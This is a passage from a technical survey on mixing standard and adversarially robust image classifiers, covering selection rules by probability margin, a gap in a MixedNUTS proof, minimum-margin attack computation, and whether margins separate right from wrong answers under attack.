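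On picture 5, the robust model gives cat 0.45, dog 0.40 and fox 0.05, and the standard model predicts fox. The robust model's top-two margin is 0.05, which is below 0.2, so the threshold rule uses the standard model's answer, fox. The mixing rule returns cat because the pairwise gap between cat and fox is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, which is above 0.2. Its scores are 0.375 for cat, 0.333 for dog and 0.208 for fox.

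Picture 6 has the same robust probabilities, but the standard model predicts dog, the robust model's runner-up. That prediction raises the score for dog to 0.5, so the mixing rule gets this picture wrong.

| Picture | Max-margin rule | Threshold rule, τ = 0.2 | Mixing rule, α = 0.833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clean | cat | cat | cat |
| 2, clean | cat | cat | cat |
| 3, clean | cat | cat | dog |
| 4, attacked | dog | cat | cat |
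| 5, attacked | fox | fox | cat |
| 6, attacked | dog | dog | dog |

The mixing rule's extra success on picture 5 is offset by a failure on picture 3. The robust model's top two classes for picture 3 are dog and fox, which are separated by a small margin and are both wrong. The standard model correctly predicts cat, but the robust model gives cat a probability of only 0.05, so the pairwise gap is again 0.40 and the mixture returns dog. The threshold rule switches to the standard model because the margin is small, and it classifies the picture correctly.

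The pairwise gap is never smaller than the top-two margin, so apart from exact ties, the mixing rule keeps the robust model's answer on every picture where the matching threshold rule does, and sometimes on others. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the robust model is right. With only two classes, if the models' answers differ, the standard model's answer must be the robust model's runner-up, so the two rules are the same.

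*MixedNUTS* overlooks this difference in one of its proofs. Bai and colleagues choose α and the settings that reshape the robust model's logits by minimising the share of the robust model's mistakes on clean pictures that it makes with a margin of at least (1 − α)/α. Their Theorem 4.4 states that, under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to maximising the mixture's clean accuracy. According to the proof, when the robust model is wrong about a clean picture, the mixture is right if and only if the standard model is right and the robust model's margin is no greater than (1 − α)/α.

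The "only if" half is true. For the mixture to be right, the pairwise gap must be at most (1 − α)/α, and the top-two margin can't be larger than the pairwise gap. The "if" half fails on picture 3, where the standard model is right and the robust model's margin is 0.05, but the mixture is wrong. We could repair the proof by replacing the margin with the gap between the robust model's top class and the correct class, or by assuming that the correct class is always the runner-up when the robust model is wrong.

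The practical effect is probably modest. The calculation can overestimate how many clean mistakes the mixture will correct, and it may lead to settings that aren't the best available. The size of the effect depends on how often the correct class is outside the robust model's top two. The accuracies that *MixedNUTS* reports are unaffected, because Bai and colleagues measured them by running the mixture.

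### What the mixing rule guarantees

The top-two margin is still the right quantity for a guarantee that has to hold whatever the standard model does. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi prove the following result for α between 1/2 and 1. Suppose that the robust model predicts class y for a picture x, and that for every perturbation δ within the attack radius,

q_y(x + δ) − q_i(x + δ) ≥ (1 − α)/α for every other class i

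Then the mixture also predicts y at every such x + δ. If y is the correct class, no attack within the radius can make the mixture wrong.

The proof takes the difference between the mixture's scores for y and for any other class i at a perturbed picture:

score_y − score_i = (1 − α)(p_y − p_i) + α(q_y − q_i)

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the worst the standard model can do is to set p_y = 0 and p_i = 1, which makes p_y − p_i equal to −1. The robust model's gap is at least (1 − α)/α by assumption. Therefore

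score_y − score_i ≥ −(1 − α) + α · (1 − α)/α = 0

No other class can score higher than y. A tie is possible if both gaps are exactly at their limits, so the system should break ties in favour of the robust model's answer.

The proof needs no assumption about how the standard model behaves, and the standard model's output does not have to be one-hot. The proof holds even if the attacker knows both networks completely and has full control over the standard model's answer. But the condition on the robust model is demanding, because it has to hold at every point within the radius, and a failed attack doesn't prove that it does.

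Without more information about the standard model, we can't improve on this guarantee. If the robust model's gap to some class i falls below (1 − α)/α at even one perturbed picture, a standard model that gives class i probability 1 there will make the mixture wrong. Picture 6 is an example. On picture 5 the robust model's margin is just as small, and the mixture is right only because the standard model predicted fox rather than dog.

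The threshold rule has the same guarantee by definition. If the robust model is correct with a margin of at least τ throughout the attack radius, the system always uses the robust model's prediction there. The max-margin rule has no comparable guarantee, because the robust model's margin would have to exceed any margin the attacker can produce in the standard model, and that margin may be very close to 1.

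### Why the robust model needs at least half the weight

When α is less than 1/2, the robust model has less than half the weight and can never meet the condition, because (1 − α)/α is greater than 1 and the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. If the standard model's output is also one-hot, the mixture always returns the standard model's answer, because that class scores at least 1 − α, which is more than 1/2, and any other class scores at most α.

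| Weight α on the robust model | Required gap (1 − α)/α |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.833 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 |

When α is exactly 1/2, the robust model meets the condition only if it gives its predicted class probability 1. *MixedNUTS* uses much higher values of α (0.999 for CIFAR-10, 0.986 for CIFAR-100 and 0.997 for ImageNet), so the required gaps are only about 0.001, 0.014 and 0.003. These gaps apply to reshaped probabilities, in which many of the robust model's uncertain answers have margins close to zero, so the same gaps would be far too small for most unmodified models.

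Bai and colleagues saw the effect of α crossing 1/2 when they mixed a standard ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one. They attacked the whole mixture with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose sharply around α = 0.5, as the formula predicts, going from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust model achieved alone. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly as α increased further. This attack is fairly weak by current standards, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

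The limit on the standard model's influence depends on mixing probabilities rather than logits. Suppose we mixed logits with α = 5/6, and the robust model's logit for cat was 4 higher than its logit for dog. If an attacker made the standard model's logit for dog 30 higher than its logit for cat, the mixture's logit for cat minus its logit for dog would be (5/6)(4) − (1/6)(30) = −1.67, and dog would win. Since logits have no upper limit, a large enough gap in the standard model's logits would make dog win for any α below 1. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, mixing probabilities also gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A constant weight worked better than adjusting the weights for each picture according to how steeply the models' outputs changed with the pixels.

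More recent results show how much a mixture's measured robustness depends on the attack. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) mixed a standard and a robust network, each with several sub-networks and a router that chooses between them. On CIFAR-10, raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered clean accuracy from 89.81% to 83.27% and raised accuracy from 67.81% to 70.73% under a 50-step PGD attack on the whole mixture.

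Those PGD figures are almost certainly too high. At α = 0.7, PGD perturbations aimed only at the standard network reduced the mixture's accuracy to 52.93%. With AutoAttack, the mixture's accuracy was 33.64% when the attack targeted the whole mixture and 14.34% when it targeted only the standard network. An attacker with access to the whole mixture could also use the perturbations made against the standard network alone, so the robust accuracy is at most 14.34%. At this α, the robust network needs a gap of 0.43 to guarantee that its prediction overrides the standard network's, and Zhang, Xu and their co-authors suggest that its predictions have low confidence. When they trained the two networks together, the lowest of the three AutoAttack results rose to 45.55%.

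### Training a separate confidence score

A margin shows how far ahead a model's top-scoring class is, but not whether that class is correct. In *Synergy-of-Experts*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022) try to predict correctness more directly. They give each model a second output, a single number trained to match the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. At prediction time, the system returns the answer of the model with the highest number.

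On picture 4, the standard model gives dog a probability of at least 0.99, so its probability for cat is at most 0.01. The robust model's probability for cat is 0.65. If the second outputs were accurate, the system would choose the robust model, even though the standard model has a much larger margin.

Even perfectly accurate second outputs wouldn't always identify a model with the right answer. Cui and colleagues argue that choosing the model with the lowest loss is at least as accurate as a majority vote, and that the model with the highest probability for the correct class has the lowest loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the first claim is true for two classes but not for three or more. Suppose two models give the correct class a probability of 0.34 and each of two wrong classes 0.33, while a third model gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. A majority vote is right,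 by two to one, but the third model has the lowest loss and its answer is wrong.

The more serious difficulty is that an attacker can also target the second output, since it too is part of a neural network. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and use only a simple linear layer for that output. They tested two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, one that lowers the chosen model's confidence score and one designed to give wrong answers the highest scores. The stronger attack reduced accuracy from 47.8% to 45.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, and from 24.0% to 21.8% at 0.07.

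These drops are small, but the tests used PGD on 1,000 pictures, and all the models in the system had adversarial training. Pairing a standard model with a robust one would be a harder test. The standard model's second output would depend on internal features that an attacker can change easily, so it could learn to recognise the attacks used in training and still give a high score to a wrong answer under a new attack. The method also requires training the models together, whereas the margin rules work with existing networks.

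In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) leave the two classifiers unchanged and train a third network to adjust α for each picture. They adapted this mixing network from a detector of adversarial inputs. *MixedNUTS* reports that the combined system's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 85.21% on clean pictures and 38.72% under AutoAttack. That is 9.99 points higher than the robust WideResNet alone on clean pictures and 3.95 points lower under attack.

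The attacker may be able to influence α in such a system, but the guarantee for the mixing rule still applies if α has a lower limit of at least 1/2. The required margin is largest when α is smallest, so the robust model needs the margin required at that limit. For example, with a lower limit of 0.8, a margin of 0.25 throughout the attack radius would be enough, even if the attacker fully controlled the mixing network.

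## Minimum-margin perturbations: definition and computation

The guarantees for the threshold and mixing rules depend on the robust model's smallest margin within the attack radius. Nobody can check every point within that radius for a deep network, so developers estimate the smallest margin by attacking the network. They must search for images that change the prediction, as in an ordinary attack, and also for the lowest margin on images where the prediction stays the same.

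### The definition and its sign

In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues define the minimum margin of a classifier around an input x as

m*(x) = the minimum of m(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where m is the probability margin. The δ that attains this minimum is the minimum-margin perturbation. They explain that a negative minimum margin means the attack has changed the prediction, and that a positive one means the classifier is robust at x.

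This explanation doesn't fit the formula if we recompute the margin for whichever class is predicted at x + δ, because that margin can't be negative. Its minimum would be exactly zero for every picture whose predicted class an attacker can change, because the top two classes must tie somewhere between the original picture and the altered one.

Using the unsigned margin would also select the wrong perturbation. Suppose one perturbation of a cat picture gives probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.22 for fox, and another gives 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The unsigned margins are 0.02 and 0.75, so the first perturbation looks worse, although the classifier still classifies the picture as a cat. The signed margins for cat are 0.02 and −0.75, which correctly rank the second perturbation as worse.

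The definition therefore needs a signed margin, with the class y fixed before the attack starts:

m*(x) = the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of p_y(x + δ) − (highest p_i(x + δ) among the other classes)

Now the minimum is negative exactly when some perturbation within the radius makes another class win.

The fixed class can be either the correct class or the one the model predicts for the unaltered picture. These differ only when the model misclassifies the unaltered picture. Then the signed margin of the correct class is negative before the attack, while the signed margin of the predicted class measures how hard it is to change the wrong prediction. *MixedNUTS* uses minimum margins only for pictures that the robust model still classifies correctly under attack, so both choices give the same class.

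We can define a minimum logit margin in the same way. It always has the same sign as the minimum probability margin, but with three or more classes, different perturbations may attain the two minima. The threshold and mixing rules compare probability margins with a constant, so for those rules we should minimise the probability margin.

### The smallest margin and the smallest change

A minimum-norm perturbation is the smallest change to a picture that flips the classifier's prediction, and its size is the picture's distance to the decision boundary. An attacker finds it by shrinking the change for as long as the prediction still flips. For a minimum-margin perturbation, the attacker instead fixes the radius, which limits the size of the change, and lowers the margin as far as possible within it.

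For a linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate both exactly. Let the logit margin of the correct class be w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move every value by up to ε. Moving value i against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by ε|w_i|, and the values don't interact, so the best attack moves all of them by the full amount. If ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, then

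minimum margin = w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁

distance to the boundary = (w·x + b)/‖w‖₁

Suppose a picture has three values, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), and a classifier has w = (4, −3, 1) and b = −0.9. The margin is 2.4 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.8, and ‖w‖₁ is 8. At a radius of 0.05, the minimum-margin perturbation is (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05), which lowers the margin to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The distance to the boundary is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) produces a tie.

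The classifier is therefore robust on this picture at a radius of 0.05, but a system that chooses between two models may still stop using its answer. With two classes, a logit margin of m is a probability margin of tanh(m/2), so the attack lowers the probability margin from 0.38 to 0.20. If the threshold τ is 0.25, the system switches to the other model. The attacker can force this switch with a radius of 0.036, little more than a third of the distance to the boundary.

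A real picture has so many pixels that the effect of each one can be much smaller. For example, if a linear classifier had an average absolute weight of only 0.01 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture, an attacker with a radius of 8/255 could still lower its logit margin by 0.96.

### Cross-entropy and the margin

Many attacks try to maximise cross-entropy, −log p_y, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. The signed margin also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives an example in which an attacker has to choose between two possible outputs. With ten classes, it could look like this:

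| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| One wrong class | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Signed margin of the correct class | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Only output B is a wrong answer, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A. Adding classes increases the difference, because the correct class's probability in A can shrink towards zero while B stays the same. Robey calls these outputs logit vectors but calculates the loss as if they were probabilities. If they were logits, the losses would be 2.29 and 1.93, so the attacker would still choose A.

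Very low or very high cross-entropy does show whether a prediction is correct. If it is below log 2, or 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. If it is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so another class has a higher one and the prediction is wrong. Between these values the prediction can be either, and the range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 4.61 for a hundred. With two classes the range disappears, and maximising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the margin.

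Croce and Hein ran APGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 49.46% when it minimised the signed logit margin, so the cross-entropy attack made the models look about 4.5 points more robust than the margin attack did.

In Robey's alternative, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises z_j − z_y for each wrong class j separately, then keeps the largest result. This gives the minimum signed logit margin because the attacker can choose the rival class and the perturbation in either order. If the result is positive, the perturbation changes the answer. A negative result rules out such a perturbation within the radius only if it is the exact maximum, which a gradient search may miss.

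Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, tested an attack of this kind on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. With 30 steps per class, it was almost as strong as AutoAttack, giving robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 points higher. Targeted APGD with 30 steps was as strong or very slightly stronger than their attack on all nine. This suggests that the gain comes mainly from targeting particular wrong classes with a loss based on the gap between logits, and less from the exact search method. Covering every wrong class takes nine searches per picture on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet.

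### Minimum-margin AutoAttack

Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to estimate minimum margins. Their version, minimum-margin AutoAttack, works as follows for each picture:

1. Run APGD-CE, the attack that maximises cross-entropy. At every step, calculate the margin, and save the perturbation if this is the lowest margin so far.
2. Run targeted APGD-DLR, which uses the difference of logits ratio, and keep updating the same record.
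3. Return the saved perturbation, whether or not it changed the prediction.

With Croce and Hein's usual settings, the first attack takes 100 steps and the second takes 100 steps for each of nine target classes, so the record covers about 1,000 perturbed versions of each picture.

We need the separate record because APGD normally keeps the point with the highest loss, which may not have the lowest margin. We have already seen this for cross-entropy, and it can also happen with the difference of logits ratio. Suppose one perturbation gives the logits 2, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4, and another gives 3, 2, −1 and −1, with the correct class first in both. The logit margins are 0.5 and 1, so the first perturbation is worse for the classifier. But the losses are −0.5/0.6 = −0.83 and −1/4 = −0.25, so APGD would keep the second, which has the higher loss.

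A more basic limitation of ordinary AutoAttack is that its original implementation doesn't record a perturbation for a picture when the attack fails to change the prediction. Measuring robust accuracy doesn't require those perturbations, since it only involves counting successes and failures. But a developer choosing a threshold needs the robust model's margins on the pictures it still classifies correctly under attack, and AutoAttack returns no perturbations for those pictures.

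Bai and colleagues leave out AutoAttack's other two members, FAB and Square Attack, because both are much slower and rarely changed a prediction that the APGD attacks had failed to change. This is good evidence that leaving them out barely affects robust accuracy, but weaker evidence about margins, since an attack can lower a margin without changing the prediction. Leaving out FAB probably matters little, because it looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, and for a robust picture that change lies outside the radius. Leaving out Square Attack could matter more if a network's gradients are misleading, because it doesn't use them.

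Even without these two, the attack is slow. On a single Nvidia RTX-8000 graphics card, attacking 1,000 pictures took 3,752 seconds on CIFAR-100 and 10,172 seconds on ImageNet, or about 4 and 10 seconds per picture.

### Why the result is too optimistic

Like measured robust accuracy, the lowest margin an attack finds is only an upper limit on the true value. A developer who treats it as exact will overestimate the system's robustness.

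In the three-value example, suppose an attack moved the first and third values correctly but left the second unchanged. The resulting logit margin would be 0.55, or a probability margin of 0.27. With τ = 0.25, the developer would conclude the system always keeps the robust model's answer on this picture. But the true minimum is 0.20, so a better attacker can force a hand-over.

The same thing happens across a whole test set. Suppose a developer sets τ as high as possible while 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers under attack still reach it. If the true minimum margins are lower than the measured ones, fewer than 98.5% of those answers will reach τ under a stronger attack, and some may no longer be correct.

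The size of the error is hard to predict because it depends on how well the attack suits the model. Bai and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 42.97% when they attacked their combined CIFAR-100 system with poorly chosen gradients, and 41.80% when they used better ones. Only a proof that the margin stays above some value at every point within the radius can bound the error.

### Estimates from the gradient

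A much faster method estimates the minimum margin from a single gradient. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use it to choose pictures for a robustness test. They give a small share of the training pictures a wrong label, train the network, and then look for the smallest perturbation that brings back the original answer. To find pictures close to a decision boundary, they calculate

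estimated minimum margin = m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

Here m(x) is the correct class's logit minus the runner-up's, and its gradient ∇m(x) gives the effect on m of a tiny change in each pixel value. The formula is a first-order Taylor estimate, which treats the margin as a linear function of the pixels. It is the linear classifier's formula with ∇m(x) in place of w, so it is exact for that classifier.

A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so the estimate may be too high or too low. Suppose that moving one pixel value by t changes the margin to 0.8 − 8t + 40t². At a radius of 0.05, the estimate is 0.4, but the true minimum is 0.5. If the last term were −40t², the estimate would still be 0.4, but the true minimum would be 0.3. The estimate also uses only the original runner-up class, so it doesn't account for any other class that overtakes the runner-up during the attack.

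Jung and Szyller also test a second-order estimate, which includes the curvature of the margin:

m(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. There is no simple formula for the worst δ, so they look for it with ten small steps on this approximation. For a CIFAR picture H has about 9.4 million entries, but they never build it, because each step needs only the product Hδ.

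The second-order term didn't help consistently. In one test, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures were relabelled with the runner-up class, and a network was trained on the set with TRADES. The network learned the wrong label for 98.0% of the relabelled pictures when they were chosen with the first-order estimate, 95.6% when they were chosen with the second-order estimate, and 23.0% when they were chosen for low margin alone. With ordinary adversarial training, the plain margin did best at 78.0%, compared with 67.4% for the first-order estimate and 71.2% for the second-order one.

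These results are about choosing pictures to relabel and don't measure how close either estimate comes to the true minimum margin. A developer could reasonably use the estimates to decide which pictures to run a full attack on. Setting a threshold from them would be riskier, since a few large errors among the smallest margins could move the threshold considerably.

### Whose margin?

A system with two models has at least three margins to attack: the robust model's, the standard model's and the combined system's. The worst perturbation generally differs for each.

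We can see this by adding a standard model to the three-value example, with weights (100, 100, 50) and a constant of −120. This model also classifies the picture correctly, with a logit margin of 5, but its distance to the boundary is only 5/250 = 0.02. The system uses the robust model's answer if that model's probability margin is at least 0.25, and the standard model's answer otherwise. The attack radius is still 0.05.

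| Perturbation | Robust model's probability margin | Standard model's signed logit margin | Answer used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 5 | Robust | Right |
| Worst for the robust model: (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05) | 0.20 | 2.5 | Standard | Right |
| Worst for the standard model: (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05) | 0.34 | −7.5 | Robust | Right |
| Compromise: (−0.05, +0.02, −0.05) | 0.24 | −0.5 | Standard | Wrong |

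The two models' weights for the second pixel value have opposite signs, so changing it in either direction hurts one model and helps the other. The worst perturbation for the robust model forces a hand-over to the standard model, which is then right. The worst perturbation for the standard model makes that model badly wrong, but the system still uses the robust model's prediction. Only the compromise perturbation both forces a hand-over and makes the standard model wrong.

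A developer who tested this system with only the two models' own worst perturbations would wrongly conclude that it was robust on this picture. The robust model's minimum margin is still useful, because if its true value were at least 0.25, no perturbation within the radius could make the system wrong. If the value is lower, such as the 0.20 here, whether the system fails depends on the standard model.

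Reshaping the robust model's logits can also change its worst perturbation, even if every prediction stays the same. Bai and colleagues search for perturbations only once, using the standardised logits, and reuse them for all 512 combinations of settings they try for their reshaping function. Repeating the search for every combination on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images would take about 22 days on the same graphics card.

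They checked this shortcut on CIFAR-100 by attacking the reshaped model directly. With the reused perturbations, 50.0% of the robust model's mistakes on clean pictures had margins at or above the threshold, compared with 66.7% with the new ones (lower is better). The new perturbations produced lower margins for the robust model's correct answers, so the threshold had to be lower to keep the same share of them, which let more mistakes through.

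## Whether the margin separates right from wrong answers under attack

Selecting by margin works only if large margins go with right answers, on attacked pictures as well as clean ones. A robust model's right answers under attack typically have larger margins than its wrong answers on clean pictures. But many of a standard model's wrong answers under attack have margins close to 1.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training makes a model's confidence a guide to whether its predictions are right. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that adversarially trained networks were much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean images. But lower overconfidence alone is not enough for a selection rule, which has to tell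 two particular groups of images apart.

### Which margins to compare

Under the threshold rule, the system keeps the robust model's answer if its margin is large and otherwise hands over to the standard model. There are four cases:

| Picture | Robust model | Standard model (usually) | What the robust margin should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | Right | Either, since both answers are right |
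| Clean | Wrong | Right | Small, to force a hand-over |
| Attacked | Right | Wrong | Large, to prevent a hand-over |
| Attacked | Wrong | Wrong | Either, since neither answer is right |

The important comparison is between attacked pictures that the robust model gets right and clean pictures that it gets wrong. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues simplify the first row further by assuming that the standard model is right on every clean picture that the robust model gets right. They say exceptions are very rare.

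Even if right answers have larger margins than wrong ones on clean pictures, and also on attacked ones, a single threshold may not separate them across both sets. Suppose a model's right answers have margins of 0.8 on clean pictures and 0.4 on attacked ones, while its wrong answers have margins of 0.5 and 0.1. Any threshold low enough to keep the right answers on attacked pictures also keeps the wrong answers on clean ones.

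### Robust models

In *Mixing Classifiers*, Bai and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a larger probability margin, on average, when it was right under attack than when it was wrong on clean pictures. Its wrong answers on clean pictures had a mean margin of 0.434 and a median of 0.378. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its right answers had a median of 0.933 and a mean of 0.768, not far below the mean of 0.854 for its right answers on clean pictures.

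In their paper on adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues report the same median under AutoAttack and a slightly higher mean, 0.774. A stronger attack can raise the mean because it turns some low-margin right answers into wrong ones. Those pictures drop out of the group, leaving the ones that are hardest to attack.

*MixedNUTS* provides broader evidence. Bai and colleagues tested robust models from eight earlier projects, with various architectures and training losses, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used minimum-margin AutoAttack, which keeps the lowest margin it finds. In every model, the median margin was larger for right answers than for wrong ones, on both clean and attacked pictures. For the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, they also compared margins on 10,000 clean pictures and 1,000 attacked ones. The model was still more confident when right under attack than when wrong on clean pictures.

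On the two CIFAR sets, the wrong answers had tiny margins, which means that another class scored almost as high. The ImageNet models had larger margins overall. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models often have no strong rival class and spread the remaining probability more evenly. Part of the difference may arise because they standardised all the logits first. With K classes, the gap between the top two standardised logits can't exceed K/√(K − 1), which is 3.3 for CIFAR-10, 10.1 for CIFAR-100 and 15.8 for the 250 classes they use on ImageNet. This limits the probability margin on CIFAR-10 to 0.73, however confident the original model was. Margins are therefore safer to compare within a model than between datasets.

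High robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that the margin separates right answers from wrong ones well, since Bai and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and margins. If one model has higher robust accuracy and another has better margins, they recommend the one that classifies more of the attacked pictures correctly with at least a certain margin.

### Why the tails matter more than the medians

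Two sets of margins can overlap a lot even when their medians are far apart. For the ResNet-18, right answers under attack have a median margin of 0.933 but a mean of 0.768. The upper half of these margins lies between 0.933 and 1, so the lower half must average between 0.54 and 0.60. The clean mistakes are skewed the other way, with a mean above the median. If the lower half of their margins averaged 0.19, midway between 0 and the median, the upper half would have to average 0.68. Many clean mistakes would then have larger margins than many right answers under attack.

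Some overlap between the margins of right and wrong answers under attack is almost unavoidable. As the attack radius grows, the lowest signed margin within it falls continuously, and the model's answer becomes vulnerable when that margin reaches zero. If a correctly classified picture's distance to the decision boundary is only just above the radius, its lowest margin will be only just above zero. A model with any such pictures will therefore give some right answers under attack with tiny margins.

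The threshold depends on the right answers with the lowest margins. To keep 98.5% of the robust model's right answers under attack, a developer has to set the threshold at the margin that only 1.5% of them fall below. Raising their median margin from 0.6 to 0.9 wouldn't change that threshold if the lowest 1.5% stayed where they were.

We estimate that the overlap roughly halves the possible gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. On clean pictures, the standard ResNet is 16.16 points more accurate than the robust WideResNet. If the ResNet's mistakes are all on pictures that the WideResNet also gets wrong, a perfect separation would gain all 16.16 points. Even after Bai and colleagues reshaped the WideResNet's logits, half of its mistakes on clean pictures had margins at or above the threshold. If the ResNet is equally accurate on both halves, the system can gain about 8.1 points. They measured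 an improvement of 7.86 points, which is close to this estimate.

### Standard models

On clean images, a standard model's margin helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard ResNet-18 in *Mixing Classifiers* had a mean margin of 0.982 when it was right and 0.698, still rather high, when it was wrong.

An attack can reverse the usual order, in which right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Bai and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100 assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers under attack than to its right answers on clean images. They describe this as common among models trained without regard to robustness.

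This happens because an attack such as PGD keeps raising the loss after crossing the decision boundary, until it runs out of steps. A standard model's logits change so quickly that the attack can get far past the boundary within the radius. In the earlier three-value example, the standard model's signed logit margin went from 5 to −7.5. With two classes, that is a wrong answer with a probability margin of 0.999.

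A standard model's margin under attack mostly reflects the attacker's choice, so we can't rely on very large margins to reveal an attack. An attacker who knew that the system distrusted margins above 0.99 could look for a perturbation that gave the wrong class a margin of 0.95, which is typical of a right answer on a clean picture.

### Why some adversarial examples must have small margins

In a 2026 paper on adversarial detection, Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this finding. They argue that a successful attack with a limited radius must leave the image close to the decision boundary, with a small margin. Both findings can be true because their argument depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the logits can change.

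Suppose a clean picture x has class y in the lead by a logit margin of m(x), and an attack produces a picture x̂ with class j in the lead by m(x̂). The attack had to erase y's lead over j, which was at least m(x), and then give j a lead over y of at least m(x̂). Under the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length ε can change the gap between two logits by at most √2·L·ε. Therefore

m(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − m(x)

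The larger the margin before the attack, the lower the limit on the wrong answer's margin after it. At a radius of 0.5 with L = 1, the two margins can add up to at most 0.71, so if the clean picture has a margin of 0.5, the wrong answer's margin can be at most 0.21. With L = 100, the limit on the sum is 70.7. An attack on a clean picture with a margin of 5 could then produce a wrong answer with a margin of 65.7, and its probability margin would be indistinguishable from 1.

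The inequality holds for both networks, but it usefully limits the attacker only when L is small. Adversarial training encourages a small L indirectly and doesn't guarantee one. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular robust network's margins reflect its vulnerability.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distance from test pictures to the decision boundary for 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Most of the networks came from RobustBench. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, they ran the FAB attack with no limit on perturbation size and used the smallest successful perturbation as the estimate. As a check, they calculated the share of test pictures that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255. This share should match robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the average difference was 1.3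 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

They then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by logit margin, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of pictures that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A perfectly margin-consistent network would score 1. In 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so between 84% and about 93% of pairs were in the same order.

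Ngnawé and colleagues also prove that a margin threshold can perfectly separate vulnerable pictures from robust ones at every attack radius if and only if the network is margin-consistent. A single pair in the wrong order, where the picture closer to the decision boundary has the larger margin, is enough to break this. At a radius between the two pictures' distances to the boundary, the closer picture is vulnerable and the other is not, so any threshold that classes the other as robust also classes the vulnerable one as robust.

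Real networks fall short of this ideal. In the 30 more consistent networks, a margin threshold that caught 95% of the pictures vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust pictures.

It flagged about 83% of the robust pictures in the other two networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, whose values of τ were only 0.28 and 0.43. The network with τ = 0.43 has a robust accuracy of 63.89%, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, so good robustness does not imply consistent margins. Both networks were trained with methods that directly try to push pictures away from the decision boundary. Perhaps such training changes the distances without changing the margins to match, but the experiment doesn't test this.

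As a repair, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the distance from the classifier's internal features. They used 5,000 training pictures with distances from FAB, including 1,000 for validation. Its output, which they call a pseudo-margin, was a better guide than the logit margin:

| Network | τ, logit margin | τ, pseudo-margin | Robust pictures flagged, logit margin | Robust pictures flagged, pseudo-margin |
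|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 82.56% | 51.13% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 83.42% | 33.00% |

Even after the repair, both networks had a lower τ than the other 30 had without it. The pseudo-margin also gives an attacker another network to target, and these tests used only clean pictures.

Kalita and Singh more recently found similar evidence for ordinary changes to a picture. In 84 runs with convolutional networks and transformers, the predictions that flipped were mostly those with small margins. For the convolutional networks, the average shift in the logits had almost no correlation with the margin (−0.02). If the logits shift by similar amounts whatever the margin, predictions with small margins will flip first. But an attacker looks for the worst change for each picture, and the logit shifts from those changes may be much less uniform.

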